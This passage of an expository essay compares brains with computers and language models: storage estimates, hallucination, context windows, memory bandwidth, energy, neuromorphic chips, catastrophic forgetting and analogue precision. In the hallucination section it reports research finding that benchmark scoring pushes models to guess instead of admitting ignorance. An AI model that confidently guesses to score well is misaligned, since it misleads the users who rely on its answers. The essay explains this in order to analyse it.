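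Epstein infers that the brain contains no stored representation of a dollar bill, and that a thousand years of neuroscience won't find one. In his account, seeing the bills changed the student's brain so that she could partly re-experience seeing one. If she practised until she could draw it perfectly, she would be better prepared to draw it, much as a pianist improves without "inhaling a copy of the sheet music". He adds that even ordinary acts of memory involve large areas of the brain, and he calls it preposterous that single neurons store particular memories.

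The computer scientist Jeffrey Shallit replied in *Yes, Your Brain Certainly Is a Computer*. He can draw a recognisable dollar bill but can't draw the mineral fletcherite, which he has never seen, even in a picture. Something in his brain must account for the difference, and he says that whatever changed can reasonably be said to store the information. This holds even if the information is spread over many neurons, because artificial neural networks also spread out the information they store.

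In *What is a “computer”?*, the biologist PZ Myers agrees with Epstein that the brain doesn't store a detailed photograph of a dollar bill, but he thinks it does store a hierarchy of associations. When a clerk in Seoul handed him Korean banknotes, he recognised them at once as money from the feel of the paper, the printed digits and the portrait, even though the colours and the face were unfamiliar.

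Shallit and Myers have the stronger argument. If a drawing lets a stranger pick out the dollar from a thousand different banknotes, it carries about 10 bits of information about the dollar. The student had no bill in front of her, so those bits came from her brain. Epstein says that experience changes the brain in an orderly way that later allows the drawing, which is a fair description of storage. The exercise does show that people don't keep exact copies. On a more charitable reading, that is all Epstein means, and he is objecting to the picture of the brain as a desktop computer full of files.

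A trained language model doesn't contain files of its training text either. Cooper and colleagues found in 2025 that the open model Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some books almost in full, including the first Harry Potter novel. Searching the model's weights for the text of the novel's opening sentence would still find nothing.

### Reconstruction in people and in models

People rebuild memories from fragments and general knowledge. Epstein cites the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who reported in 1932 that people retell the same story differently and that their versions drift further apart over time. In later experiments, people who hear a list such as "bed, rest, tired, dream" often recall hearing "sleep", which was not on it.

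Language models make similar-looking mistakes. A model may supply a plausible author, journal and year for an article that doesn't exist. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues (2025) trace part of the problem to facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from countless examples, but nothing about a person predicts their birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, they expect a model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after its first stage of training. They also asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

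They blame testing for the rest. Most benchmarks give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model scores higher on average if it guesses, and developers tune their models to do well on benchmarks.

In both cases, general knowledge fills a gap in the record, but people often know that the gap is there. Shallit can say at once that he has no idea what fletcherite looks like, while a model may describe it anyway. If Kalai and colleagues are right, this difference comes partly from how developers score answers, and better scoring could reduce it without changing how the model stores facts.

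Inexact recall is a weak reason to place machines far from human ability, because people have it too. Pineda repeats an older complaint that nobody can store a bank's customer records in a neural network, but bank clerks don't memorize those records either. They look them up, and a language model with access to the database can do the same.

### Working memory, RAM and the context window

Working memory is what a person holds in mind while doing something, such as a phone number on the way to the phone. McGill University's *Human Memory versus Computer Memory* compares it to RAM, the fast memory a computer uses for its current programs. Both have limited room and lose their contents easily. Chatham's fifth difference is that working memory, unlike RAM, seems to hold pointers to long-term memory.

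The psychologist George Miller estimated that people can hold about seven items in working memory, give or take two. What counts as an item depends on what the person already knows. The digits 191419391945 are too many for most people, but someone who sees them as the years 1914, 1939 and 1945 has only three things to remember. Because items can hold different amounts of information, it is hard to state the size of working memory in bits. Chatham is right that RAM is a poor model of it, since a gigabyte of RAM holds the same number of bytes whatever they mean.

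For a language model, the closer comparison to human working memory is the context window, the number of tokens the model can take in at once. Several current models accept about a million tokens, enough for half a dozen long novels and far more than human working memory can hold. Attention retrieves from this text by content and can recover the exact words.

The size of a context window overstates how much text a model can use, though. Modarressi and colleagues (2025) hid one fact in a long text and asked a question that shared hardly any words with it. For example, the text might mention that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question would be who has been to Dresden. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered 99.3% of the questions correctly with short texts but 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, where most of the other models lost more than half of their accuracy. A model finds the fact by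 matching a cue to a key, and over long texts the match was much less reliable when it depended on meaning instead of shared words. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the figures are weak evidence about the newest ones, but they show why the advertised length of a context window does not measure working memory.

The window holds both the current problem, which a person would keep in working memory, and everything the model has learned since the conversation began, which a person would start to move into long-term memory. A new conversation normally starts with an empty window.

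### How much does a brain store?

Forecasters who estimate the brain's operations sometimes estimate its storage too, and published estimates of storage vary even more than those of operations. The storage estimates come from either multiplying the number of synapses by the information each might hold or measuring how much people remember.

Moravec estimated the brain's memory capacity from its synapses. He supposed that molecular adjustments let each synapse take a number of distinguishable states, "lets say one byte's worth", and multiplied by 100 trillion synapses to get 100 million megabytes. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, count one bit for each of 500 trillion synapses. They warn that some synapses can encode several bits and that synapses aren't fully independent.

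In 2015, Bartol and colleagues replaced a guess about how much information a synapse can store with an estimate based on measurements. In a piece of rat hippocampus, a region important for memory, they found places where one axon made two synapses on the same dendrite. Both synapses had the same history of signals, so any difference in their size showed how imprecisely the tissue sets synaptic size. The synapses in each pair were nearly the same size. Given the full range of sizes in the sample, the team concluded that a synapse has at least 26 distinguishable strengths, so each could store about 4.7 bits (log₂ 26). Applying this figure to the whole human brain assumes that its synapses resemble those in the rat hippocampus.

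In *How Much Do People Remember?*, Landauer (1986) used behaviour to estimate how fast people take in and lose lasting information, and how much they need for the things they do from memory. People retained roughly two bits per second from tasks such as reading and looking at pictures. Over 70 years of 16-hour days, that comes to about 3 billion bits before forgetting, and Landauer's estimates centred on about a billion. Zheng and Meister's estimate of the rate of human behaviour, ten bits per second, gives an only somewhat higher limit of 25 billion bits, or about 3 gigabytes, over 80 years of days and nights.

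In 1950, Alan Turing gave a range of 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ binary digits for the brain's storage capacity and leaned towards the lower values. He thought people use only a very small fraction of it for the higher types of thinking and most of the rest to retain visual impressions.

The table converts these figures to the same units, with 8 bits to a byte. The last row is for a language model with a trillion weights, the size of Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 from July 2025, stored at 8 bits per weight. The developers of the leading closed models don't publish their models' sizes.

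| Estimate | Basis | Bits | Bytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer | What people retain and use | 10⁹ | 125 megabytes |
| Turing, low end | Judgement | 10¹⁰ | 1.25 gigabytes |
| Turing, high end | Judgement | 10¹⁵ | 125 terabytes |
| Trazzi and Yampolskiy | 1 bit × 5 × 10¹⁴ synapses | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 63 terabytes |
| Moravec | 8 bits × 10¹⁴ synapses | 8 × 10¹⁴ | 100 terabytes |
| Bartol and colleagues | 4.7 bits × 6 × 10¹⁴ synapses | 2.8 × 10¹⁵ | 350 terabytes |
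| Trillion-weight model | 8 bits × 10¹² weights | 8 × 10¹² | 1 terabyte |

The highest estimate for the brain is nearly three million times the lowest. Better measurements of synapses won't close this gap, because Landauer counted the information people can show they have kept, while a synapse count gives the number of states the hardware could take, whether or not the brain uses them to remember anything. Ralph Merkle points out in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* that the brain is highly redundant, so its synapses may not all add to its capacity.

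A Hopfield network has the same kind of gap on a small scale. When Hopfield reduced each weight to its sign, a single bit, the weights of a 100-neuron network had room for about 5,000 bits, but the network could store at most about 1,250 bits of patterns. Sharing weights among memories reduced capacity by a factor of four, far less than a factor of a million.

Skills may account for much of the remaining gap, because synapses also have to support seeing, walking and understanding speech, which tests of what people remember from a text or a picture hardly measure. Landauer speculated that people can retrieve facts so flexibly because they have far more hardware than the facts require. Nobody has shown how much of the gap each explanation covers.

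The two methods give similar results for language models. Morris and colleagues (2025) trained small models on random data, which a model can only memorise, and found that the models stored about 3.6 bits per weight. If that holds for much larger models, a model with a trillion weights can memorise about 3.6 trillion bits, a little under half of the space its weights take up at 8 bits each.

How close a model comes to human storage therefore depends on which estimate of human memory is used. Landauer's figure implies that the trillion-weight model has 8,000 times the storage of a person, while the figure based on Bartol and colleagues implies that a person has 350 times the storage of the model. Stone similarly gives the brain about 300 times as many connections as GPT-4, but doubts that competence depends only on size, since a bee does complex things with around 100,000 neurons.

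The model has hundreds of times fewer weights than the brain has synapses, which are their rough equivalent. But the content it has memorised is thousands of times larger than Landauer's estimate of human memory, which fits the everyday observation that language models can recall facts from far more subjects than any one person. Neither ratio measures how well the model does tasks that take more than recall.

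Lack of storage was never the main obstacle. Turing wrote that he would be surprised if a machine needed more than 10⁹ bits to play his imitation game, in which it tries to pass for a person in written conversation. Ordinary personal computers had disks of that size in the 1990s but couldn't play it well. At five cents per gigabyte, the 2017 price that Trazzi and Yampolskiy quote, disk space for the highest estimate in the table would have cost about $17,500.

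## Memory and processing in the same place: data movement and learning during use

A synapse both stores a weight and applies it, so the stored value never has to travel to a processor. Using the synapse can also change the weight. Chatham lists this as the eighth difference between brains and computers.

A conventional computer has to move data between memory and the processor. In an example from Ulmann, computing x = a(b + c) takes six instructions. Three load a, b and c from memory, one adds, one multiplies and one stores the result, so four of the six only move data. Larger problems need proportionally less data movement, but it still limits how fast a language model can generate text. Keeping memory separate from the processor also lets a computer use a stored number a billion times without changing it, which is why a model can run without learning.

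### Waiting for the weights

A language model with 70 billion weights takes up 70 gigabytes at one byte per weight. To generate a token, the processor normally has to read all of them, although some models use only part of their weights for each token. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor from 2022, reads 3.35 terabytes per second from its memory, so the time per token is

70 × 10⁹ bytes ÷ (3.35 × 10¹² bytes per second) ≈ 0.021 seconds

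or 21 milliseconds. A single user gets at most 48 tokens per second.

The arithmetic takes far less time. Each token takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 140 billion operations. The H100 can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so this takes 0.07 milliseconds. Its arithmetic units are idle for the rest of the 21 milliseconds, so a chip with ten times the FLOP/s and the same memory would be no faster.

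Here the chip does useful work at about a three-hundredth of its rated speed. A forecaster who used the rated speed would overestimate the useful speed by eight doublings, or eight to twelve years of progress at the rates Bostrom used.

Processing speed has grown faster than memory bandwidth. Ma and Patterson (2026), in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, report that the 64-bit FLOP/s of Nvidia's processors rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022, while memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. By the figures in *PAT* (2025), Nvidia's V100 could do 139 operations in the time it took to read one byte, and the much newer B200 can do 312. Generating text for one user takes about two operations for each byte read.

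Reading a prompt is much more efficient than generating text, because the model processes the prompt's tokens together and uses each weight many times after fetching it. *FengHuang* (2025) estimates that the model Qwen3 needs roughly 100 times more data per operation when it writes than when it reads. Chain of thought therefore requires a lot of data movement, since the model must fetch the weights again for each extra token.

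### Spreading the cost over many users

Companies avoid much of this problem by serving many users at once. The chip reads a weight, applies it to one token of each user's text and then moves on to the next. With 30 users, reading the weights still takes 21 milliseconds, but the chip produces 30 tokens in that time, or about 1,400 per second. At about 300 users, the arithmetic in this example would take as long as reading the weights.

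A real chip reaches its limit sooner because attention uses the keys and values of all the earlier tokens in a conversation. The chip has to store these separately for each user and read them again for every new token. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a 70-gigabyte model leaves only 10 gigabytes for all the conversations.

Adding users makes tokens cheaper but doesn't speed up any one user's answer. An operator can do that by dividing the weights among several chips. Eight H100s could each read an eighth of the model in 2.6 milliseconds, although they would also spend time exchanging results. Ma and Patterson argue that delays in these exchanges now matter more than the amount of data the links can carry.

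If a machine fetched one byte for every spike that arrives at a synapse in the brain, an estimated 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ each second, it would need 10 to 1,000 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth. That is the combined bandwidth of 3 to 300 H100s. Separating memory and processor therefore makes a brain-sized computation more expensive but doesn't put it beyond current machines. A forecast should count bandwidth as well as FLOP/s.

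### Energy and the brain's 20 watts

Moving a number also takes much more energy than multiplying it. In a 2014 survey of then-current chips, the engineer Mark Horowitz estimated that multiplying two 32-bit floating-point numbers took about 4 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). Fetching one such number from main memory took more than 600 picojoules, at least 150 times as much. Newer chips use less energy for both, but the gap remains. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) says that accessing main memory still takes about 100 times as much energy as accessing memory on the processor itself.

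The whole brain runs on about 20 watts. Ulmann finds that it does about 36,000 times more operations per watt than the Frontier supercomputer, which draws 22.7 megawatts. That ratio assumes that the brain does 38 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and it uses Frontier's speed on 64-bit arithmetic, which is far more precise than neural networks need. An H100 GPU does nearly 3 × 10¹² 8-bit operations per second per watt. If each spike at each synapse counts as one operation, the brain does between 5 × 10¹¹ and 5 × 10¹³ per second per watt, so it could be anywhere from six times less efficient than the H100 to eighteen times more efficient.

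Comparing energy per task avoids guessing how many operations the brain does. A person who composes text at the speed of an advanced typist, two words per second, uses about 10 joules of brain energy per word. An H100 at its full 700 watts that generates 48 tokens (about 36 words) per second for one user uses 19 joules per word. If it serves 20 users at that speed, it uses about 1 joule per word. These figures exclude cooling, training and any hidden reasoning before the answer, and a word from a 70-billion-weight model may not be as valuable as a word from a person. Still, the gap is far smaller than the million-fold difference between 20 watts and 22.7 megawatts.

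A 500-million-weight language model runs on an Nvidia board that draws at most 15 watts. This contradicts the neuroscientist Srikanth Ramaswamy's claim, in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK*, that no neural network could ever operate on 20 watts, though the claim is more plausible for large models. In the same article, Leo Kozachkov of IBM Research says it is hard to choose a fair comparison because it is unclear whether the brain's training includes hundreds of millions of years of evolution or only one lifetime.

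None of this matters much to whether human-level AI is feasible. Human-level AI doesn't have to run on the brain's 20 watts, and an H100 uses about 7 cents' worth of electricity an hour at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. Energy does affect how many such machines the world could run, and at what price.

### Chips with memory beside the processor

Several groups have built chips that copy the brain's arrangement more closely. IBM's NorthPole has 256 cores, each with its own memory, and keeps all of a model's weights on the chip while it runs. It reads this memory at 13 terabytes per second, almost four times the H100's rate, despite being made with an older manufacturing process. But it holds only 192 megabytes of weights and intermediate results, while an H100's memory holds about 400 times as much.

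An 8-billion-weight model therefore needs 84 NorthPole cards, as DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues (2025) report in *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration*. The cards served 28 users at once with 2.8 milliseconds between tokens. Their six servers drew 10 kilowatts, which works out at about 1 joule per token. To fit the model, DeBole and colleagues cut its weights to 4 bits each and retrained it briefly. It then averaged 56.8 on 19 benchmarks, compared with 56.4 for the original.

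Larger models need many more cards. DeBole and colleagues calculate that a 120-billion-weight model would take 440 of them in two racks. A trillion weights at 4 bits each would fill more than 2,600 chips, with no room for anything else. This is why Ma and Patterson think on-chip memory alone is not enough. The companies Cerebras and Groq tried to build AI processors without external memory, but language models became too large for their chips and both later had to add it.

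Intel's Hala Point, a system of 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, is closer to biology (Intel, 2024). Its artificial neurons send signals only when they have something to pass on, as spiking neurons do. It supports 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, draws at most 2,600 watts and has 16,000 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth, well above the range estimated earlier for the brain. However, a human brain has roughly 800 to 8,000 times as many synapses (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵). Intel's headline figure of 15 trillion operations per second per watt comes from a test network with nine in ten connections removed and random noise as its input, so it is weak evidence of how efficiently the system would run a useful model.

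Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*, adapted a 370-million-weight language model for Loihi 2 and estimated that it would generate 41.5 tokens per second at 0.4 joules per token. A 500-million-weight transformer on the 15-watt Nvidia board generated about 15 tokens per second at 0.8 joules per token, but averaged 51 on six language tests, against 40 for the adapted model. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) estimates a further 5.4-fold gain in speed and energy for a 370-million-weight model in which most neurons are inactive at any moment. Both papers' estimates are based on partial hardware tests.

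Putting memory next to the processor doesn't guarantee efficiency either. SpiNNaker2, another brain-inspired chip, performs at most 2.7 trillion operations per second per watt, according to its developers in *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (2026). That is about half the figure that *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives for the H100. Much of the local memory is also wasted, because a layer of a network rarely fills the cores it occupies. *Memory Wall is not gone* (2026) puts the waste at 70 to 99% of memory bits in current brain-inspired chips. One image-recognition network with 36 million bits of weights takes up 4 billion bits on 16 of Intel's first-generation Loihi chips.

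Conventional designs are also moving memory and processors closer together. Ma and Patterson recommend stacking them on separate but adjacent chips, which they say gives two to five times the usual bandwidth per watt. Building processors into the memory chips would give five to ten times, but programmers would have to split a language model into pieces of 32 to 64 megabytes that hardly interact.

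The most extreme proposal builds the weights into the chip's metal wiring. In simulations, *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025) finds that such a chip would generate 36 tokens per joule, about 1,000 times as many as an H100. In that comparison, the H100 generates only about 45 tokens per second, a speed typical of serving a single user, so an H100 serving many users at once would be much more efficient. The proposed chip would have memory and processing in the same place, as a synapse does, but it could not learn, because changing the weights would mean manufacturing new chips, at an estimated $44.3 million each time.

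Most brain-inspired chips have a milder version of this limitation. They run models already trained on ordinary graphics processors. Copying the brain's layout gives them some of the brain's efficiency, but not its ability to learn while it works.

### Why new learning destroys old learning

A model that learns during use by continuing to train on whatever it encounters tends to lose what it had learned before, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989. They trained a small network to add one to a number and then trained it to add two. The network lost most of the first set of sums almost as soon as it started on the second.

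A network with two weights is enough to show the cause. Its output is

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

Suppose a network that outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has learned fact A, that the input (1, 1) should give 2, and both weights are 1. Fact B is that the input (1, 0) should give 3. Training on B alone raises w₁ to 3 but leaves w₂ unchanged because x₂ is 0. The network now gets B right but gives 4 for A. Training that keeps switching between A and B finds the weights 3 and −1, which satisfy both facts.

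Large models have the same difficulty because each of their billions of weights contributes to many abilities. Their initial training avoids it by mixing all subjects together, but after release, new information arrives in whatever order it becomes available.

Brains evidently retain old knowledge better as they learn. In 1995, James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that this is because people have two learning systems. The hippocampus quickly records individual experiences in separate groups of neurons, so new memories hardly disturb old ones. The cortex learns slowly and stores general knowledge in shared connections. During sleep and rest, the hippocampus replays recent experiences to the cortex, which mixes them with older material and adjusts a little each time.

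They illustrated the need for replay with a network that already knew some facts about plants and animals. When they taught it only about penguins, it lost some of what it knew about other birds and fish. When they mixed penguins in with the familiar examples, it learned about penguins more slowly but kept what it already knew. The theory also fits the fact that people with damage to the hippocampus can hardly form new memories of events but keep many old ones.

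### Working around fixed weights

Developers normally release a model with its weights fixed, and forgetting is only one of the reasons. Benchmark results, safety reviews and integration tests apply to one exact set of weights, and *In-Cell Learning* (2026) treats losing these assurances as a bigger drawback of learning during use than the computing time it takes. Learning during use also creates a privacy risk. *RADE* (2026) points out that people can sometimes extract memorised text from a language model, so a model that learned from one customer might reveal that customer's data to another.

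New information can instead go into the context window. A model can follow an unfamiliar company's rules as soon as they appear in the prompt, without any training. The window is like the hippocampus in that both allow quick learning from a single exposure. But nothing moves from the window into the weights afterwards, and everything in it takes up memory and bandwidth for as long as the conversation lasts.

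External memory lasts longer. The model or the software around it saves notes or documents and retrieves the relevant ones later. *DYNA* (2026) stores new facts this way, as a network of linked items. The model's weights never change, so adding facts can't cause catastrophic forgetting. This approach works well for facts when the search finds the right one.

Skills are harder to write down. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested eight methods on a model with 8 billion weights that had to learn to use software tools, then answer financial questions, then biology questions. One method left the weights unchanged and rewrote the model's instructions at each stage. It raised the score on the financial questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of the gain disappeared when the method rewrote the instructions for biology. Keeping knowledge in text therefore doesn't protect it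 if the same text has to serve every task and is repeatedly revised.

Developers can also retrain the model on a mixture of old and new data, much as the cortex is thought to learn. This is effective, but the amount of old data to rehearse grows as the model learns more. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) consider it too inefficient for a lifetime of experience. The model also goes out of date between training rounds.

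### Writing new knowledge into the weights

Researchers have recently had some success in making weight changes less destructive. Lin and colleagues replaced one layer of a 1.3-billion-weight model with a million memory slots, only a few of which the model uses for each token. To teach the model a fact, they changed only the 500 slots that it used heavily for that fact but rarely for ordinary text. After they taught it 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, its score on a separate set of general-knowledge questions fell by 11%. The score fell by 89% in a model whose weights could all change, and by 71% with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights.

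This resembles the hippocampus's use of separate groups of neurons. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) added similar memory slots to models that others had already trained and again found little forgetting.

*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) uses the context window to guide changes to a model's weights. One copy of the model, the teacher, has a worked example in its prompt. Another copy, the student, answers the same question without the example, and training moves its predictions towards the teacher's. Because the student trains on its own answers, its weights change less than they would if it learned to copy text from another source. The method taught one model three skills in sequence with no loss of the earlier ones.

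The researchers also taught a 7-billion-weight model about natural disasters that happened after its original training. It answered 89% of questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after ordinary training on questions and answers. A model that always received the right article in its prompt scored 91%. The method takes about four times as long as ordinary training, works poorly on small models and still causes some forgetting.

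Learning facts one at a time is harder. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-weight model on twenty invented facts, such as the existence of a metal that melts when it gets cold. They finished training on each fact before starting the next, and after the last one they asked the model about the first nineteen.

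| Training for each fact | Correct answers about earlier facts |
|---|---|
| The same statement in two formats | 1% |
| Self-teaching on answers the teacher wrote | 13% |
| Self-teaching on the model's own answers | 27% or 31%, depending on how training measured error |
| 24 varied examples, including questions and consequences | 46% |

The self-teaching methods are closely related to Shenfeld and colleagues' technique, so its good results don't carry over to every kind of learning. Even the best method lost more than half after twenty facts, far worse than a person would do with a short list of surprising claims.

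Some trace of the lost facts remained, though. O'Neill and colleagues looked at the facts on which the model failed every question after training on repeated statements. The model still gave the original sentences a higher probability than before it learned the facts, and typically kept 69% of the increase (on a logarithmic scale). Whether a fact survived also depended on how they taught the later facts, and hardly at all on how they had taught the fact itself. Both findings suggest that later training makes knowledge unusable before it destroys it, which leaves room for better methods.

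*A Deafening Silence* (2026) traces much of the forgetting to the weights that produce tokens rarely seen in the new text. Training keeps lowering the probability of these tokens because they hardly ever appear. A one-line change to the training procedure removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in models of up to 12 billion weights.

A model also has to replace information that is no longer true. In *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, the self-teaching methods kept old skills well but were slow to replace outdated facts. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, was better at replacing them but was sensitive to errors in the rewards, and no method did well at everything.

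All these experiments used models far smaller than the leading ones, and larger size could help or hurt. Shenfeld and colleagues found that their method's advantage grew with model size, while *CLaaS* (2026) cites evidence that forgetting gets worse in larger models.

### Does fixed learning block human-level AI?

The forum post *Why Brains Beat AI* lists plasticity, the brain's ability to keep changing its own network, among the features that human-level AI may need and that current models lack. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued more concretely in 2025 that new employees are often of little use at first but become valuable over months, as they learn from their mistakes and pick up how the business works, whereas a language model starts every session in the same state. He compared this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and giving written notes to the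 next, so that no pupil would learn to play, however good the notes were.

The main reply is that a machine has to learn something only once. A medical school has to train every doctor separately, but a company can train one model and run it on thousands of machines. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton adds that copies can learn from different experiences and combine the changes to their weights. People have to pass on what they know through speech and writing. Conveying 70 gigabytes would take nearly 1,800 years at the 10 bits per second that Zheng and Meister estimate for human behaviour, compared with about a minute over a 10-gigabit network connection.

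Copying is possible because the weights are ordinary digital numbers that software can read out and load elsewhere. Hinton pointed out in 2022 that hardware could save a great deal of energy by letting each chip learn to use its own analogue quirks, as a brain does. The learned weights would then work only on that chip and would be lost with it. Digital chips such as NorthPole avoid this problem, but a machine that matched the brain's efficiency in Hinton's way would lose the ability to copy what it had learned, which is the best advantage machines have to set against the brain's plasticity.

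Copying a trained model is a strong reply where many people need the same knowledge, such as tax law or a programming language. It helps little with knowledge that exists in only one place. An accountant might spend a year learning which of a firm's records are unreliable. A model doing the same job couldn't get that knowledge from another copy, so it would have to learn it on site, through notes, a long context or changes to its weights.

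Learning a job over several months is also a cognitive task people can do, so a machine that couldn't do it would fall short of human-level AI by definition, however much it knew on the first day. The machine could learn the job without changing its weights if its notes worked as well as an employee's memory. A direct test would give a model and a new employee the same job for six months and compare how much each improved. If the model improved less, more operations per second would not obviously help, because training on new material would overwrite just as much old knowledge on a faster chip.

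## Analogue signals, noise and numerical precision

Hinton's chips would store what they learned in analogue form instead of as digital numbers. The first difference on Chatham's list is that brains are analogue and computers are digital.

An analogue signal can take any value within a range, while a digital signal takes one of a fixed set of values, usually 0 and 1. McGill University gives the vinyl record as an example of analogue storage, because its groove varies continuously with the music. *The machine of a new soul* (The Economist, 2013) explains that in an analogue computer, 0.5 volts stands for one number and 1 volt for another. A digital circuit treats any voltage near the top of its range as 1 and any voltage near the bottom as 0, so small disturbances don't change the value it reads. The Economist says digital machines won out because of this lack of ambiguity. Ulmann puts more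 weight on the falling price of digital machines and the difficulty of reprogramming an analogue computer, which could mean moving hundreds of cables by hand.

### A neuron is partly digital

Spikes look digital because a neuron either fires or doesn't, and all its spikes have about the same size and shape. But before it fires, the neuron adds up its inputs as a continuously varying voltage, and the rate and timing of its spikes also vary continuously. Luo adds in Nautilus that most neurons in the retina don't spike but pass on voltages of varying size, which can carry more information than spikes.

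Von Neumann pointed out that a single process can switch between digital and analogue forms several times. Spikes make a muscle contract in a continuous movement, and receptors that sense the movement send new spikes. Engineers can copy this mixture. The artificial neurons in Spikey, a chip from the University of Heidelberg, build up charge until they reach a threshold and then send a digital pulse.

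Some critics go further and conclude that digital machines lack something thought requires. Edge's *Analog...The Revolution That Dares Not Speak Its Name* claims that no single deterministic machine will ever think as people do, because creative thinking needs machines that can make mistakes and abandon logic. But the essay makes a wide exception for "non-deterministic networks of deterministic machines". Language models usually pick each token at random from the likely candidates, and a developer who distrusts software-generated randomness can get it from a chip that measures electrical noise instead.

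*Alan Turing and Neural Computation* (2022) quotes Turing's 1950 concession that the nervous system is "certainly not a discrete-state machine". Turing didn't think this mattered for his imitation game. Suppose an interrogator asks an analogue machine for the value of π, and it gives a slightly inaccurate answer. A digital computer can't predict that exact answer, but it can choose at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with 3.14 the most likely. The interrogator would then find it very hard to tell the two machines apart.

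### How much a noisy signal can carry

A voltage between 0 and 1 volt has infinitely many possible values, but noise makes most of them impossible to tell apart. If random disturbances limit a receiver to distinguishing steps of 10 millivolts, it can recognise about 100 levels. One choice among 100 equally likely levels carries

log₂(100) ≈ 6.6 bits

Any finer detail in the voltage is noise. Halving the noise doubles the number of levels, which adds one bit.

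Luo estimates that most quantities in the nervous system, including firing rates, have a precision of 1 in 100 at best. A 32-bit number in a computer can take 4.3 billion values, which is 43 million times as many as a quantity with 100 levels, but it uses only about five times as many bits.

Some of the brain's noise comes from its synapses. A synapse releases its chemical signal only some of the time when a spike reaches it, so a neuron can respond differently to the same stimulus. Hsi-Ping Wang and colleagues at the Salk Institute combined recordings of living neurons with a simulation of a cat's visual cortex to study how neurons fire reliably despite this noise. According to Communications of the ACM, neurons fired most reliably when about 30 signals arrived at almost the same time. They were much less likely to fire with fewer than 20, and having more than 40 did not improve reliability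 further.

A simple calculation gives the same pattern. Suppose each synapse passes on a spike half the time, and a neuron fires if at least 10 signals get through. With 20 incoming spikes it fires 59% of the time, and with 30 it fires 98% of the time. With 40 it almost always fires, so further inputs would add almost no reliability. According to Wang, evolution stopped there because perfect reliability takes resources and slightly unreliable results are good enough.

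Brains can also reduce noise by averaging. If n neurons carry the same information and their errors are independent, the error of the average is smaller by a factor of √n. In Luo's example, 100 neurons with a precision of 1 in 100 together reach 1 in 1,000, or about 10 bits. By the same rule, seven neurons can match the precision of an 8-bit number. Matching a 32-bit number would take nearly 2 × 10¹⁵ neurons, about 20,000 times as many as a brain has. In practice it would take even more, because neurons that receive the same faulty input share its error, which averaging can't remove.

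Analogue signals don't give brains an advantage in precision. Electronic analogue computers are only somewhat more precise than brains. Ulmann puts their typical resolution between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000, or 10 to 13 bits.

### Von Neumann's argument for short chains

In a long calculation, errors add up and later steps amplify the early ones. From his experience with computers, von Neumann thought that tasks as complicated as the brain's would require ten or twelve decimal places of precision. Yet nerves signal the strength of a stimulus by how often they fire, usually 50 to 200 times a second, and he estimated that this code was precise to only two or three decimal places.

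Suppose each step of a calculation doubles the error. A number accurate to 1 part in 100 becomes useless after seven steps, and one accurate to twelve decimal places after about 40. Each extra bit of precision allows one more step. Von Neumann concluded that the brain must use shorter chains of calculation than ordinary mathematics. His example was the retina, which has a short chain of synapses.

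He also thought that the brain gained reliability in return for its lower precision. One wrong digit can turn a number in a computer into nonsense, but if a nerve loses one spike out of 100, the firing rate changes by just 1%. The nerve's message depends on a statistical property of the whole train of spikes. *Brain Wars* quotes an early text on the perceptron, a forerunner of today's neural networks, that took up this argument and called for a mainly statistical mathematics of the brain.

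Von Neumann's conclusion holds for calculations that pass continuous quantities from one step to the next. Other calculations can run for many more steps, because a system can stop errors from growing by rounding each result to the nearest of a few permitted values. Digital circuits do this with noisy voltages, and a Hopfield network does it when it repairs a damaged pattern. A person can do hundreds of steps of long division on paper because each step ends in a definite digit. In a language model, small numerical errors disappear at the end of each pass unless they change which token the model picks.

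### Networks with infinitely precise numbers

Mathematicians have studied whether exact analogue values would give brains an ability that no digital computer could have. In theory they would. Siegelmann (1996), in *The simple dynamics of super Turing theories*, describes a network in which each neuron updates its state by the rule

x_i(t + 1) = σ(sum over j of a_ij × x_j(t) + sum over j of b_ij × u_j(t) + c_i)

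Here the x's are the neurons' states, the u's are external inputs, and a, b and c are constants. The function σ leaves values between 0 and 1 unchanged, sets negative values to 0 and sets values above 1 to 1.

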